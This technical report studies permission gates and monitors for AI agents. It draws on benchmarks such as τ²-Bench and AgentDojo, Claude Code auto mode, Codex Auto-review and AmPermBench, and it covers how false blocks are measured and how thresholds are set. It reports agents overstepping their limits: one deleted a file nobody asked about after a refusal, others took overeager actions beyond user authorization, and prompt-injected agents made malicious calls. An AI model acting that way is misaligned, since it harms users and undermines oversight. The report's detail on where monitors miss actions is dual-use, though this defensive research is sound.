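Most of the published trials use one of two benchmarks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced one of them, *τ²-Bench*, in which the agent works in customer service for an airline, a retailer or a phone company. The airline part has 50 tasks, 2,000 reservations and 12 tools, six of which can change records. A second language model plays the customer from a script. The agent receives the company's policy as a document, but the airline's tools don't enforce it, so a forbidden cancellation still goes through.

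*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a run in the airline and retail tasks succeeds only if the final database is right and the agent has told the customer the essential information. A change that breaks the policy therefore often makes the run fail too. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues report that its error rate in the older retail tasks is 40%, and its critical error rate is 12%. These errors occur with and without the gate, so they mostly add noise.

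AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel booking and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. *AgentDojo* (2024) separates user tasks, such as adding a calendar event, from injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals. A tester can run a user task alone to measure benign utility, or plant an injection in material the agent reads. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Pairing them with injections gives more than 900 attacked cases in the version that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

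Both benchmarks can score a gated run wrongly by counting calls that the gate refused. The τ²-bench scorer replays the recorded calls in a fresh environment without a gate, where a refused call would run, so Reddy and colleagues delete refused calls from the record first. AgentDojo counts one Slack injection as successful if the attacker's calls appear in the log, even if they were refused. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) corrected those results by hand in *Progent*. In 11 of 105 attacked Slack runs, Yu and colleagues found that AgentDojo had scored the attack as successful although their gate had refused all three malicious calls.

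### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran each airline task five times per condition with gpt-4o-mini. The four gates covered cancellations, baggage, passenger counts and writes to records the agent hadn't read. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates to 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points with an interval from 4.0 to 21.2. When they repeated the trial with 15 new runs of each task per condition, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

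A gate can change a run only if it refuses something, which gives a useful check on where a gain comes from:

overall effect ≈ share of tasks where the gate fires × effect on those tasks

The table splits the airline results this way. It also includes a trial with the stronger gpt-5.2, which Reddy and colleagues did not repeat.

| Model and tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Change in points |
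|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired (26 tasks) | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini, no gate fired (24 tasks) | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 |
| gpt-5.2, a gate fired (18 tasks) | 30 of 90 (33.3%) | 60 of 90 (66.7%) | +33.3 |
| gpt-5.2, no gate fired (32 tasks) | 123 of 160 (76.9%) | 119 of 160 (74.4%) | −2.5 |

For gpt-4o-mini, the gates fired on 52% of tasks, and the success rate on those tasks was 19.2 points higher with the gates than without them. Those tasks supplied 25 of the 31 extra successes, or 10.0 points (0.52 × 19.2) of the overall 12.4-point gain. The other six successes came from tasks where the gates did nothing, so 10 points is a better estimate of the gates' own effect.

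Sorting tasks by what happened in the gated runs can bias the comparison. If the agent happens to attempt no violation in a task's five gated runs, the task goes into the "no gate fired" group, and the same luck makes success in those runs more likely. This could account for part of the 5-point rise. A tester can avoid the bias by also replaying the gates over the ungated runs and putting a task in the "gate fired" group if the gates refuse a call in either condition.

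How often the gate fires also limits how far the gain carries over to other work. On eight tasks chosen because they provoke violations, success rose by 30.0 points in the same runs. An operator whose agent rarely attempts a forbidden change should expect almost no gain.

With gpt-5.2, the gates fired on fewer tasks but helped more on each, and overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the benefit to a stronger model is much less certain.

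Reddy and colleagues also removed one gate at a time from a set of five. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6. One of those others was the passenger-count gate, which had made no false blocks, so a gate can avoid false blocks and still not help the agent finish. But they give no intervals, and differences this small could be due to chance. The 2-point drop is also hard to reconcile with their view that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain, unless the other gates block many of the same calls.

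### After a refusal

Even with the gates on, gpt-4o-mini failed two thirds of its runs on the tasks where a gate fired. A refusal keeps a forbidden change out of the database, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

Some tasks only require the agent to decline a request. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking record, which the customer's claims can't change. Gated agents passed this task in all 16 runs, and no ungated set-up passed more than 1 of 16.

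Other agents get stuck, as gpt-4o-mini did on the task where a gate kept refusing it. Yu and colleagues saw a more extreme case in AgentDojo's workspace suite. In two attacked runs, a Llama agent kept proposing changes until the conversation no longer fit in the model's memory. The gate refused all 82 proposed changes, and AgentDojo scored both runs as successful attacks.

A refusal can also lead the agent to take a worse action. In another attacked workspace run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which nobody had asked it to delete. The gate allowed this because the user's request contained a 1 as a list number, which the gate treated as a file name. Counting the first refusal as one false block would leave out the harm from deleting file 1.

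In the gpt-5.2 trial, the gates fired and success fell on three tasks. Reddy and colleagues treat these drops as real harm from the gates. They had chosen the four gates using the cheaper model, and they warn that rules tuned on one model may overblock another.

The retail trial by Reddy and colleagues shows how a gate can interfere with an agent that is already correcting itself. The retail tools check many conditions themselves, such as whether an order is still pending before cancelling it. A forbidden call returns an error, and the agent can fix the call and try again. A gate adds little here, and this one had a bug that made it refuse corrected retries the tool would have accepted. With the gate, successful runs across eight tasks fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The interval for the difference includes zero, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the bug.

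None of these trials separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the message that comes with it. Reddy and colleagues' gates return a reason, so the agent may succeed because it has just read the relevant rule. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they did not test a more forceful prompt. A third condition, in which the gate refuses the same calls with only a generic error, would show how much the explanation contributes.

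### Safe completion and fewer changes

A run can also pass the task scorer while breaking rules. Yu and colleagues therefore report safe completion, the share of runs that pass the scorer and break none of the rules encoded in their hand-written checker. The table gives their τ²-bench results with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, using ten compiled rules for the airline tasks and five for the retail tasks.

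| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Changes made per run | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Violations per run | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The difference in plain task success could be chance in both domains. For the airline, it is +8.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +18.0. For retail, it is −2.2, with an interval from −7.9 to +3.5. The airline gain is clearer in a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If a task succeeds in c of n runs:

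pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the n runs)

A task with three successes in five runs has a pass^2 of 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The average pass^3 across the airline tasks rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and the interval for that gain excludes zero.

Safe completion rose by 15.2 points for the airline tasks and 6.8 points for the retail tasks. The retail gain depends on how one interprets the disputed confirmation clause. If one "yes" covers a whole batch of changes, the retail gain falls to 0.7 points (interval −4.6 to +5.9) and the airline gain falls to 12.0.

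With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but nearly all the missing ones were violations. The number of changes that broke no encoded rule fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate didn't lower violations simply by stopping the agent from doing anything. In retail, the number of such changes rose from 423 to 542, which suggests that the agent often obtained the missing confirmation and then made the change properly.

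The result with Llama-3.3-70B is less reassuring. Airline success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the number of changes that broke no rule fell from 54 to 26. The gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet 117 of those runs passed. At least 89 runs therefore passed without any change, because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the bookings alone. An agent whose gate refused every change would have passed them too. Testers who use these tasks should include such a gate as a third condition, to see how much of a gain depends on which changes the gate refuses.

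### The cost when nobody attacks

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, refusing a payment usually makes the task fail, so a gate's harm to legitimate work is easier to see. Yu and colleagues ran 16 tasks three times per condition without an attack. They compared their NOMOS gate with Progent, using the same model to run the agent and to write Progent's rules.

| Condition | Benign utility | Change in points (95% interval) | Task success under attack | Successful attacks |
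|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 79.2% (38 of 48) | | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 70.8% (34 of 48) | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 62.5% (30 of 48) | −16.7 (−31.2 to −4.2) | 52.1% | 5.6% |

With only 16 tasks, the trial can't establish that the NOMOS gate reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, or that it does so less than Progent. The 8.3-point gap between the two has an interval from −4.2 to +25.0. The comparison also slightly favors NOMOS, because its developers had revised the banking policy after seeing runs of the same tasks. Under attack, the gated agent completed slightly more of the users' tasks than the undefended one, because the blocked injections no longer disrupted its work.

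The loss varied enormously across the four suites:

| Suite | Benign utility, no gate | Benign utility, gate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | −22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | −76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |

Yu and colleagues attribute the spread to where the target of an action comes from. Their main rule allows a message, booking or payment only if the user named its target, though in banking it also allows past payees. Banking users mostly name a payee or pay someone they have paid before. A Slack user might ask the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent finds the link by reading a message, which is also how it would find an attacker's link, so the rule refuses both,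 and no adjustment within the rule can separate them.

This explanation fits the results well. The rule admitted 29 legitimate changes in the attack-free Slack, travel and workspace runs, so it does not simply block every change. But Yu and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the four suites and have not used it to predict how much the gate would interfere with legitimate work in a new one. The gate also appears to interfere little in travel partly because one of its rules there is weak. For new calendar events, it checks only that the user asked for some change, which lets legitimate events through but also admitted one that an attacker had planted.

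### Progent and CaMeL

Progent can allow targets that the agent discovers. The model that writes its rules also proposes updates as tool results arrive, while fixed code checks each call against the current rules. In a test by Shi and colleagues with gpt-4o, these updates raised the Slack agent's benign utility from 61.9% to 90.5%. With weaker models writing the rules, such as gpt-4o-mini, the updates added little utility and let many more attacks succeed. In the current version, a logic solver detects any update that would widen the agent's permissions and holds it for approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

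Shi and colleagues say Progent maintains utility on AgentDojo while reducing successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues quote utility figures from Progent's second version of 79.4% without the gate and 76.3% with it, a loss of about 3 points. In their own banking trial, the loss was 16.7 points, but they used a different model and only one of AgentDojo's four suites, so the two results don't conflict.

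CaMeL changes more than the check on each call. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one model receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and when. A second model reads untrusted material but can't call tools. The surrounding software tracks where each value came from and applies security policies to the calls. They describe the loss of utility as "comparatively modest". Yu and colleagues quote a fall from 84% to 77% in CaMeL's main result, and losses of 3 to 32 points across six model configurations.

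These losses can occur even when no policy refuses a call. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to multi-agent systems and tested the extension with no security policies enabled. It still lowered utility, though less with stronger models. The agent has to plan before it reads anything, and some tasks are hard to plan that way.

### Why success can rise despite false blocks

A gate can refuse legitimate calls and still raise the success rate, because a paired trial measures only the balance of what the gate rescues and what it ruins. Let v be the share of runs in which the gate stops a violation that would have failed the task, and r the chance that the agent then recovers. Let f be the share of runs that would have succeeded but contain a false block, and q the chance that the false block ends the task. If no run contains both:

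change in success = v × r − f × q

Suppose that v is 30%, r is 40%, f is 10% and q is 50%. Success rises by 12 percentage points and falls by 5, for a net gain of 7, even though one run in ten contains a false block. A gate with no false blocks and a v of 17.5% would produce the same gain. On traffic where v is only 1%, the first gate would lower success by 4.6 points, even with the same rules and the same rate of wrongly refused calls as in the benchmark.

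For the same reason, lost utility differs from a false-positive rate. Lost utility counts failed tasks, while a false-positive rate is the fraction of checked legitimate calls that the gate blocks. Utility doesn't drop when the agent recovers from a false block, or when the gate blocks legitimate calls in a task the agent would have failed anyway. On the banking tasks, the NOMOS rules lowered a Llama agent's utility by 2.1 points instead of 8.3, but that agent completed only 37.5% of the tasks without the rules.

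Utility can also fall when the gate refuses nothing. The gated Gemma agent completed four fewer banking runs than the undefended one, and Yu and colleagues found that part of this gap came from runs with no refusals. To measure both false blocks and task completion in one trial, a tester has to log every call the gate checks, label the refusals and a sample of the admitted calls, and record whether the agent finished the task after each false block.

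## Measuring false blocks in live use

A paired trial covers only the tasks the tester chose. Live traffic contains requests nobody thought to test, so an operator has to keep measuring after launch. It is safest to run the gate first in shadow mode, where it logs its decisions but blocks nothing. The operator then turns on enforcement and has people review a random sample of the refused calls, and later a sample of the admitted calls as well.

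### Shadow mode

AgentCore, whose rules are deterministic, has a shadow mode called LOG_ONLY. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an operator can apply the mode to a single policy or to the whole set. AgentCore evaluates a log-only policy on every request, but only the active policies decide whether the call runs. An operator can therefore test a new rule on live traffic while the old rules still protect the tools.

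AgentCore counts how many requests each log-only policy matched and how many decisions the policy would have changed if it had been active. Suppose a log-only policy forbids refunds to new customers and matches 40 requests, 25 of which an active spending cap already blocks. The policy would change the other 15 decisions. Any new false blocks are among those 15, so reviewers should start there.

AWS treats a sustained count of zero changed decisions as a sign that a log-only policy won't block current traffic. But AgentCore tests each log-only policy against the active policies, not against other log-only ones. If an operator drafts one log-only policy that permits a new tool and another that forbids some uses of it, the second shows no changed decisions, because AgentCore already refuses every call to a tool that no active policy permits. Once the operator activates both, the second starts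 blocking calls.

Live traffic can expose a fault that an offline test missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a deterministic rule that looks for repeated boilerplate, which can be a mark of fabricated text. The developers' offline test showed no false alarms, but it had only four harmless cases. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately share. With enforcement on, this false block would have happened every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the system fired on nothing for the next 26 days. This is good evidence that the fault was gone, but it doesn't show what the rule would catch.

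Operators often run a new gate in shadow mode beside an existing one and look at where the two gates disagree. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports such a comparison, over 30,204 calls, between a rule-based gate and Nous, a new gate that judges calls by their meaning. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had allowed, and it wrongly flagged four more. The count of four leaves out any legitimate call that both gates refused, because the comparison treats that as agreement. The reviewer had developed Nous and could see its verdicts.

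A gate that is too strict blocks nothing in shadow mode, which can make it look better than it is. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares models that predict which permissions a task needs. RoBERTa-large withheld at least one required permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku. The paper recommends RoBERTa-large for observation, where its mistakes don't block any actions. With enforcement on, that 21% of tasks would fail or wait for the user to grant the missing permission.

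In shadow mode, as in a replay, the agent never sees a refusal, so rules that count calls are harder to test. Under a limit of ten calls a minute, an agent that makes 30 calls in a minute produces 20 would-be refusals, but with enforcement on it might have slowed down after the first. But calls in shadow mode do run, so reviewers can see what they did. Harmful calls run too, which is a good reason to keep the existing protections on during the test.

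### Reviewing refusals and admitted calls

Once the gate enforces its rules, people label a random sample of refusals against the written standard and break down the results by rule and tool. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no false refusals in 1,000 simulated trials of a gate for robots, and attributes this partly to the simulation's clear line between authorized and unauthorized actions. It predicts false refusals in real use and recommends tracking them by type of action and by environment.

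An operator can also watch signals every day that take less work to collect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for Auto-review, a mode of its coding agent Codex in which a second model approves or denies requests to act outside a sandbox. OpenAI tracks the rates of approval and rejection, the added delay, how often users override a decision and which commands come up for review most often. A jump in overrides after a rule change is a good reason to review that rule. The override rate isn't an error rate, though, because users override only the refusals they notice and care about.

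Reviewing admitted calls takes more effort because few of them should have been stopped. Suppose a gate admits 49,000 calls in a week, 2,000 that change something and 47,000 that only read data. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 12 changes. If reviewers instead label 200 changes and 100 reads, and find four changes that the gate should have stopped, they would estimate that it missed 2% of changes, or 40 that week. If they find no bad reads among the 100, as many as 3% of all reads (about 1,400) could still be bad. The operator should therefore report misses for changes and reads separately.

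*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's review of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can't provide a false-negative rate. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

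### Letting some refused calls through

Payment firms let through a random share of suspicious payments and wait for chargebacks. There is usually nobody to dispute an agent's call, so letting it run doesn't automatically produce a label. Under the written-policy standard, the outcome doesn't matter, so reviewers can label the refusal without running the call.

A pass-through sample is more useful under the harm standard, because reviewers can see a call's effect instead of guessing it. Because the sampled calls are let through at random, the operator can also measure how refusals affect the agent's work, by comparing how often the agent finishes its task when the gate refuses a call and when it lets a similar call run.

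The simplest way to limit the risk is to admit only actions that the operator can undo, such as edits to files under version control. A fixed list of tools and arguments should define what counts as reversible, not the agent's description. As with card payments, the program should make one random decision per session and log the probability for later weighting.

The result then covers only reversible actions. Suppose a gate refuses 1,000 calls in a month, 600 of them reversible. The operator lets 60 of the 600 through at random, and 45 turn out to be legitimate, so about 450 of the 600 refusals were false blocks. Anywhere from none to all of the other 400 could also be false blocks, so the total lies between 450 and 850, before sampling error. People have to review a sample of those 400 without seeing an outcome.

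Some actions that can't be undone can still run on a copy. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built CAPER, which does this for coding agents' shell commands. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network off. It then gives a short report of file changes, attempted connections and output to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot. In one case, a command for a database migration also deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB.

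An operator who only wants to measure false blocks can restore the snapshot after each dry run and give the report to a reviewer, while the agent still receives its refusal. The report can make labelling much more accurate. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a model blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks when it saw only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when it also saw the report. But restoring the snapshot can't undo effects outside the sandbox, and a command that depends on the time or the environment may behave differently in a dry run than in a real one.

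For actions that are neither reversible nor easy to simulate, the operator can send a random sample of blocked calls to a person with the authority to approve them. The analysis has to include the calls this person rejects, because counting only the approved calls would make the gate look too strict.

| Refused call | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control | Let it run, and undo it if it was wrong |
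| Database migration | Run it on a copy |
| Refund above the limit | Run it only if an authorized person approves |
| Customer data sent to an unknown address | Never let it through |

Random admission should never apply to payments, messages to other people, deletions without a tested backup, or changes to permissions and security settings. It should never apply to anything that could expose a secret either, because nobody can recall a leaked credential. An operator should also exclude any session that shows signs of planted instructions.

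Companies already treat many of these actions separately. Anthropic puts data leaks in a category that auto mode is designed never to approve. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block recursive deletes outright. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

### Claude Code's auto mode

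Auto mode in Claude Code is the best-documented gate in live use. Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the built-in starting mode on every plan.

The first two tiers are rules that can allow a call but can't block it. Tier 1 allows tools that can't change anything, along with whatever the user's settings permit. Tier 2 allows file edits inside the project folder. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to tier 3, a language model, so the false blocks Anthropic reports are the model's errors.

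The model works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about calls the first one flagged. The table gives Anthropic's published error rates.

| Test set | Error | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 internal calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
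| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

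Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which calls were benign. It describes the 10,000 only as real tool calls from employees. If it counted all of them as benign, the 0.4% is a deny rate, and the false-positive rate could be lower if some refusals were correct. If it relied on employees' approvals, some harmful calls could be labeled benign and some benign calls labeled harmful.

It is also unclear whether the 10,000 calls include those that tiers 1 and 2 allow automatically. Anthropic says it evaluated the full pipeline, which could mean all three tiers or only the model's two stages. If 7,500 of the calls never reached the model, the roughly 40 false blocks would be 1.6% of the 2,500 that did.

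OpenAI's figures for Codex show how much the denial rate depends on which actions are counted. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox with fixed limits, and only requests to go beyond those limits reach Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions reach Auto-review and it denies seven, or 1.0% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions.

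The snapshot also gives a rough idea of how the sandbox's fixed limits would perform as a gate on their own. If Codex refused every action beyond those limits, it would refuse 720 actions, or 7.2% of the total. The reviewer found 713 of these acceptable. If the reviewer is right, about 99% of the refusals would be false blocks. The proportions depend heavily on how an operator configures the sandbox.

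Auto mode may miss new overeager actions more often than its measured miss rates indicate. The 52 overeager actions in the test set come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to help decide what the model should read.

The published rates also describe an older version of the model. Anthropic has since strengthened it against synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the false-positive rate rose as a result.

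### The AmPermBench results

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found far higher error rates. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete code branches or stored files. Many are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also has jobs with similar names that the user hasn't authorized the agent to touch.

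Ji and colleagues used a fixed rule to determine which targets each request authorized, then had a model compare each of the agent's 253 attempted changes with those targets. A person checked 50 of the model's judgments and agreed with 44.

| Changes | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 22 | 89 | 27 | 115 | 19.8% | 81.0% |
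| 160 that reached the model | 22 | 47 | 27 | 64 | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| 93 that tier 2 allowed | 0 | 42 | 0 | 51 | 0% | 100% |

Ji and colleagues emphasize that their false-negative rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed AmPermBench to test the boundary of what a user has authorized. Leaving out the changes that tier 2 allowed without consulting the model narrows the 64-point gap by about 11 points. The other 53 reflect some mixture of harder tasks, different labels and the way Anthropic collected its 52 actions. Separating these effects would require labeling both sets by the same standard.

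The false-positive rates of 19.8% and 0.4% may differ largely because the two tests count different calls. AmPermBench leaves out all calls that only read data, while Anthropic's 10,000 calls may include them. If each of AmPermBench's 128 sessions had contained about 42 more harmless calls, all of them allowed, the total would have been about 5,500 safe calls, and the same 22 false blocks would have given a rate of 0.4%.

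The kind of change also explains some of the difference. The false-positive rate was 9.2% for low-impact targets, such as a development queue, and 34.8% for high-impact ones, such as production systems. Requests to restart services produced 13 of the 22 false blocks. The agent sometimes retried a blocked command, and each retry was counted separately.

The environment, in which permitted and forbidden targets look alike, probably explains more of the missed unsafe changes than vague wording does. The model and rules together missed 80.8% of unsafe changes when the request was an explicit command and 87.8% when it was vaguest, but the lowest rate, 72.7%, came at the second most explicit of the four levels. If vagueness were the main cause, explicit commands should have led to far fewer misses. Ji and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the benchmark is too small to test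 them properly and the effect of wording is hard to separate from that of task type.

The choice of tasks also affects block precision. In this test, 56% of the attempted changes were unsafe, and 27 of the 49 refusals were correct, a precision of 55%. If only 0.1% of attempted changes were unsafe and the two error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 0.1%.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on a different set of tasks. They paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless twin that had the same request, files and command, and differed only in the code of the tool that the command runs. Any block of a twin's command is therefore a false block, and nobody has to label it. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins, a rate between the other two. They used a substitute model as its classifier, so they did not test exactly the product that Anthropic ships.

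The same test shows why a false-block rate should be reported with a miss rate. CARE, which uses fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a model, blocked only 2.0% of the twins. But 69.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval system at all. Another system, Qwen3Guard, had no false blocks because it never blocked anything. The 102 twins come from only 13 projects, so small differences between the systems mean little.

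### User approval as a label

The easiest label to collect for a call is the user's own decision to approve or reject it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. If they read each prompt carefully, this would be strong evidence that nearly all of the calls were legitimate.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

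Testers and auto mode both stopped 137 of the commands, auto mode alone stopped 800, and testers alone stopped six. An evaluator who treats a tester's approval as proof that a command was legitimate would count all 800 as false blocks.

| Measure for auto mode | All commands counted as dangerous | Tester's decision used as the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 937 | 137 |
| False blocks | 0 | 800 |
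| Block precision | 100% | 15% |
| False-negative rate | 11% | 4% |

Using the testers' approval as the label counts 800 correct blocks as false ones. It also makes auto mode seem to miss fewer dangerous commands, because the testers approved most of the ones it missed.

A user's approval is very weak evidence that a particular refusal was a false block. If half of a gate's refusals are false blocks, and users would approve 97% of the legitimate refused calls and 86.4% of the harmful ones, then 53% of the calls they approve are legitimate. That is barely higher than the 50% among all refused calls.

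A rejection is also weak evidence that a call was harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users stop 13.6% of those, dangerous calls make up less than 1% of all their rejections. Most of the others may only mean that the user wanted something done differently. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to pay attention to some questions, but they may reject a safe plan because they dislike it.

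The tester study has limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Every planted command was dangerous, so the study can't measure how often auto mode blocks legitimate ones. Still, the approval rate in real use would have to be very different for single clicks to be reliable labels.

OpenAI's usability figure for Auto-review is based on employees' approvals. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer accepted 99.1% of requests that employees had approved in March 2026. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals of requests that an employee approved without looking closely. If nearly all of the approved requests were legitimate, 0.9% is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate for requests of this kind. The 0.9% figure doesn't cover legitimate requests that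 employees rejected.

Auto-review's miss rates come from separate synthetic tests, in which it failed to deny 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections. OpenAI built these tests because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

Approval is more useful when the person has enough time and the right evidence to judge. An operator could ask someone to review a few refusals after the session, with the policy and the conversation in view, and mix in some calls known to be harmful. The share of the harmful calls that the reviewer catches would show how far to trust the reviewer's other labels.

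### Sessions with a denial

Gusto, a payroll software company, analyzed its own use of auto mode and found at least one denial in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing down legitimate tasks. One Gusto engineer says the denials he saw made sense.

The 10% can't establish either point, because Gusto doesn't report how many of the denials were wrong. They were probably a mix of false blocks and correct refusals, but either alone could account for the figure. At Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4% per call, and with independent errors, 10% of sessions would contain a false block if each had about 26 legitimate calls.

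A session with one denial also counts the same as a session with twenty, and the number of calls per session is unknown. If denials were independent, the deny rate would be about 0.2% per call with 50 calls per session, or about 1% with ten. To turn the 10% into an error rate, Gusto would need to count the calls the model checked and label a random sample of the denials.

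## Setting thresholds against the cost of false blocks

A fixed rule, such as a ban on payments to unknown accounts, has one rate of blocking legitimate calls and one rate of allowing bad ones on a given set of calls. With a numeric limit, such as the largest payment an agent may send, both rates depend on the setting, so the possible pairs form a curve. A lower limit stops more bad payments but also blocks more legitimate ones. To choose a point on the curve, an operator has to put a number on the harm from each kind of error.

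### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a call is harmful, C_fb the cost of a false block, and C_fa the cost of a false allow. Each cost is relative to the correct decision on the same call, so a correct decision has zero cost.

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_fb

expected cost of admitting = p × C_fa

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fb is less than p × C_fa. Rearranged, this says that the gate should block when:

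p > C_fb ÷ (C_fb + C_fa)

If a false block costs $8 and a false allow costs $600, the gate should block any payment with more than a 1.3% chance of being bad (8 ÷ 608). It should therefore block even a payment that is 98% likely to be legitimate. Up to 75 false blocks are worth accepting for each bad payment stopped (600 ÷ 8).

The estimated cost of a false block has to include what happens after the refusal. Suppose each false block costs $2 in delay, and one in four also ends the task, which then takes $24 of staff time to finish. The average cost per false block is $2 + 0.25 × $24 = $8.

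An operator can estimate p for a group of calls from a labelled log, although a deterministic gate doesn't estimate it for each call. For a fixed rule, the group is every call the rule refuses, and p is the rule's block precision, the share of those refusals that are correct. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate was right in 2 of 42 rejections, so it is worth using only if a false allow does more than 20 times as much harm as a false block. Operators should measure precision on live traffic, because benchmarks contain far more violations.

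The same reasoning applies when comparing two versions of a gate. When Yu and colleagues repaired their Slack rule, the share of attacks that led to an executed call fell by 14.3 percentage points, but benign utility fell by 42.8 points, three times as much. If one run in ten contains an attack, the stricter version is better only if a successful attack does more than 27 times as much harm as a failed task. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, it must do about 3,000 times as much harm.

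### A spending cap on 10,000 payments

A hypothetical agent proposes 10,000 payments a month, of which 20 are bad. Its operator is choosing between three caps, and the costs are again $8 and $600.

| Cap | Legitimate payments refused | Bad payments stopped | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 600 | 18 | 6.0% | 10% | $6,000 |
| $500 | 150 | 14 | 1.5% | 30% | $4,800 |
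| $1,000 | 40 | 9 | 0.4% | 55% | $6,920 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | $12,000 |

The $500 cap costs $4,800 in total: 150 × $8 for the false blocks plus 6 × $600 for the bad payments it misses. It is the cheapest of the three caps, although it has neither the lowest false-positive rate nor the lowest false-negative rate.

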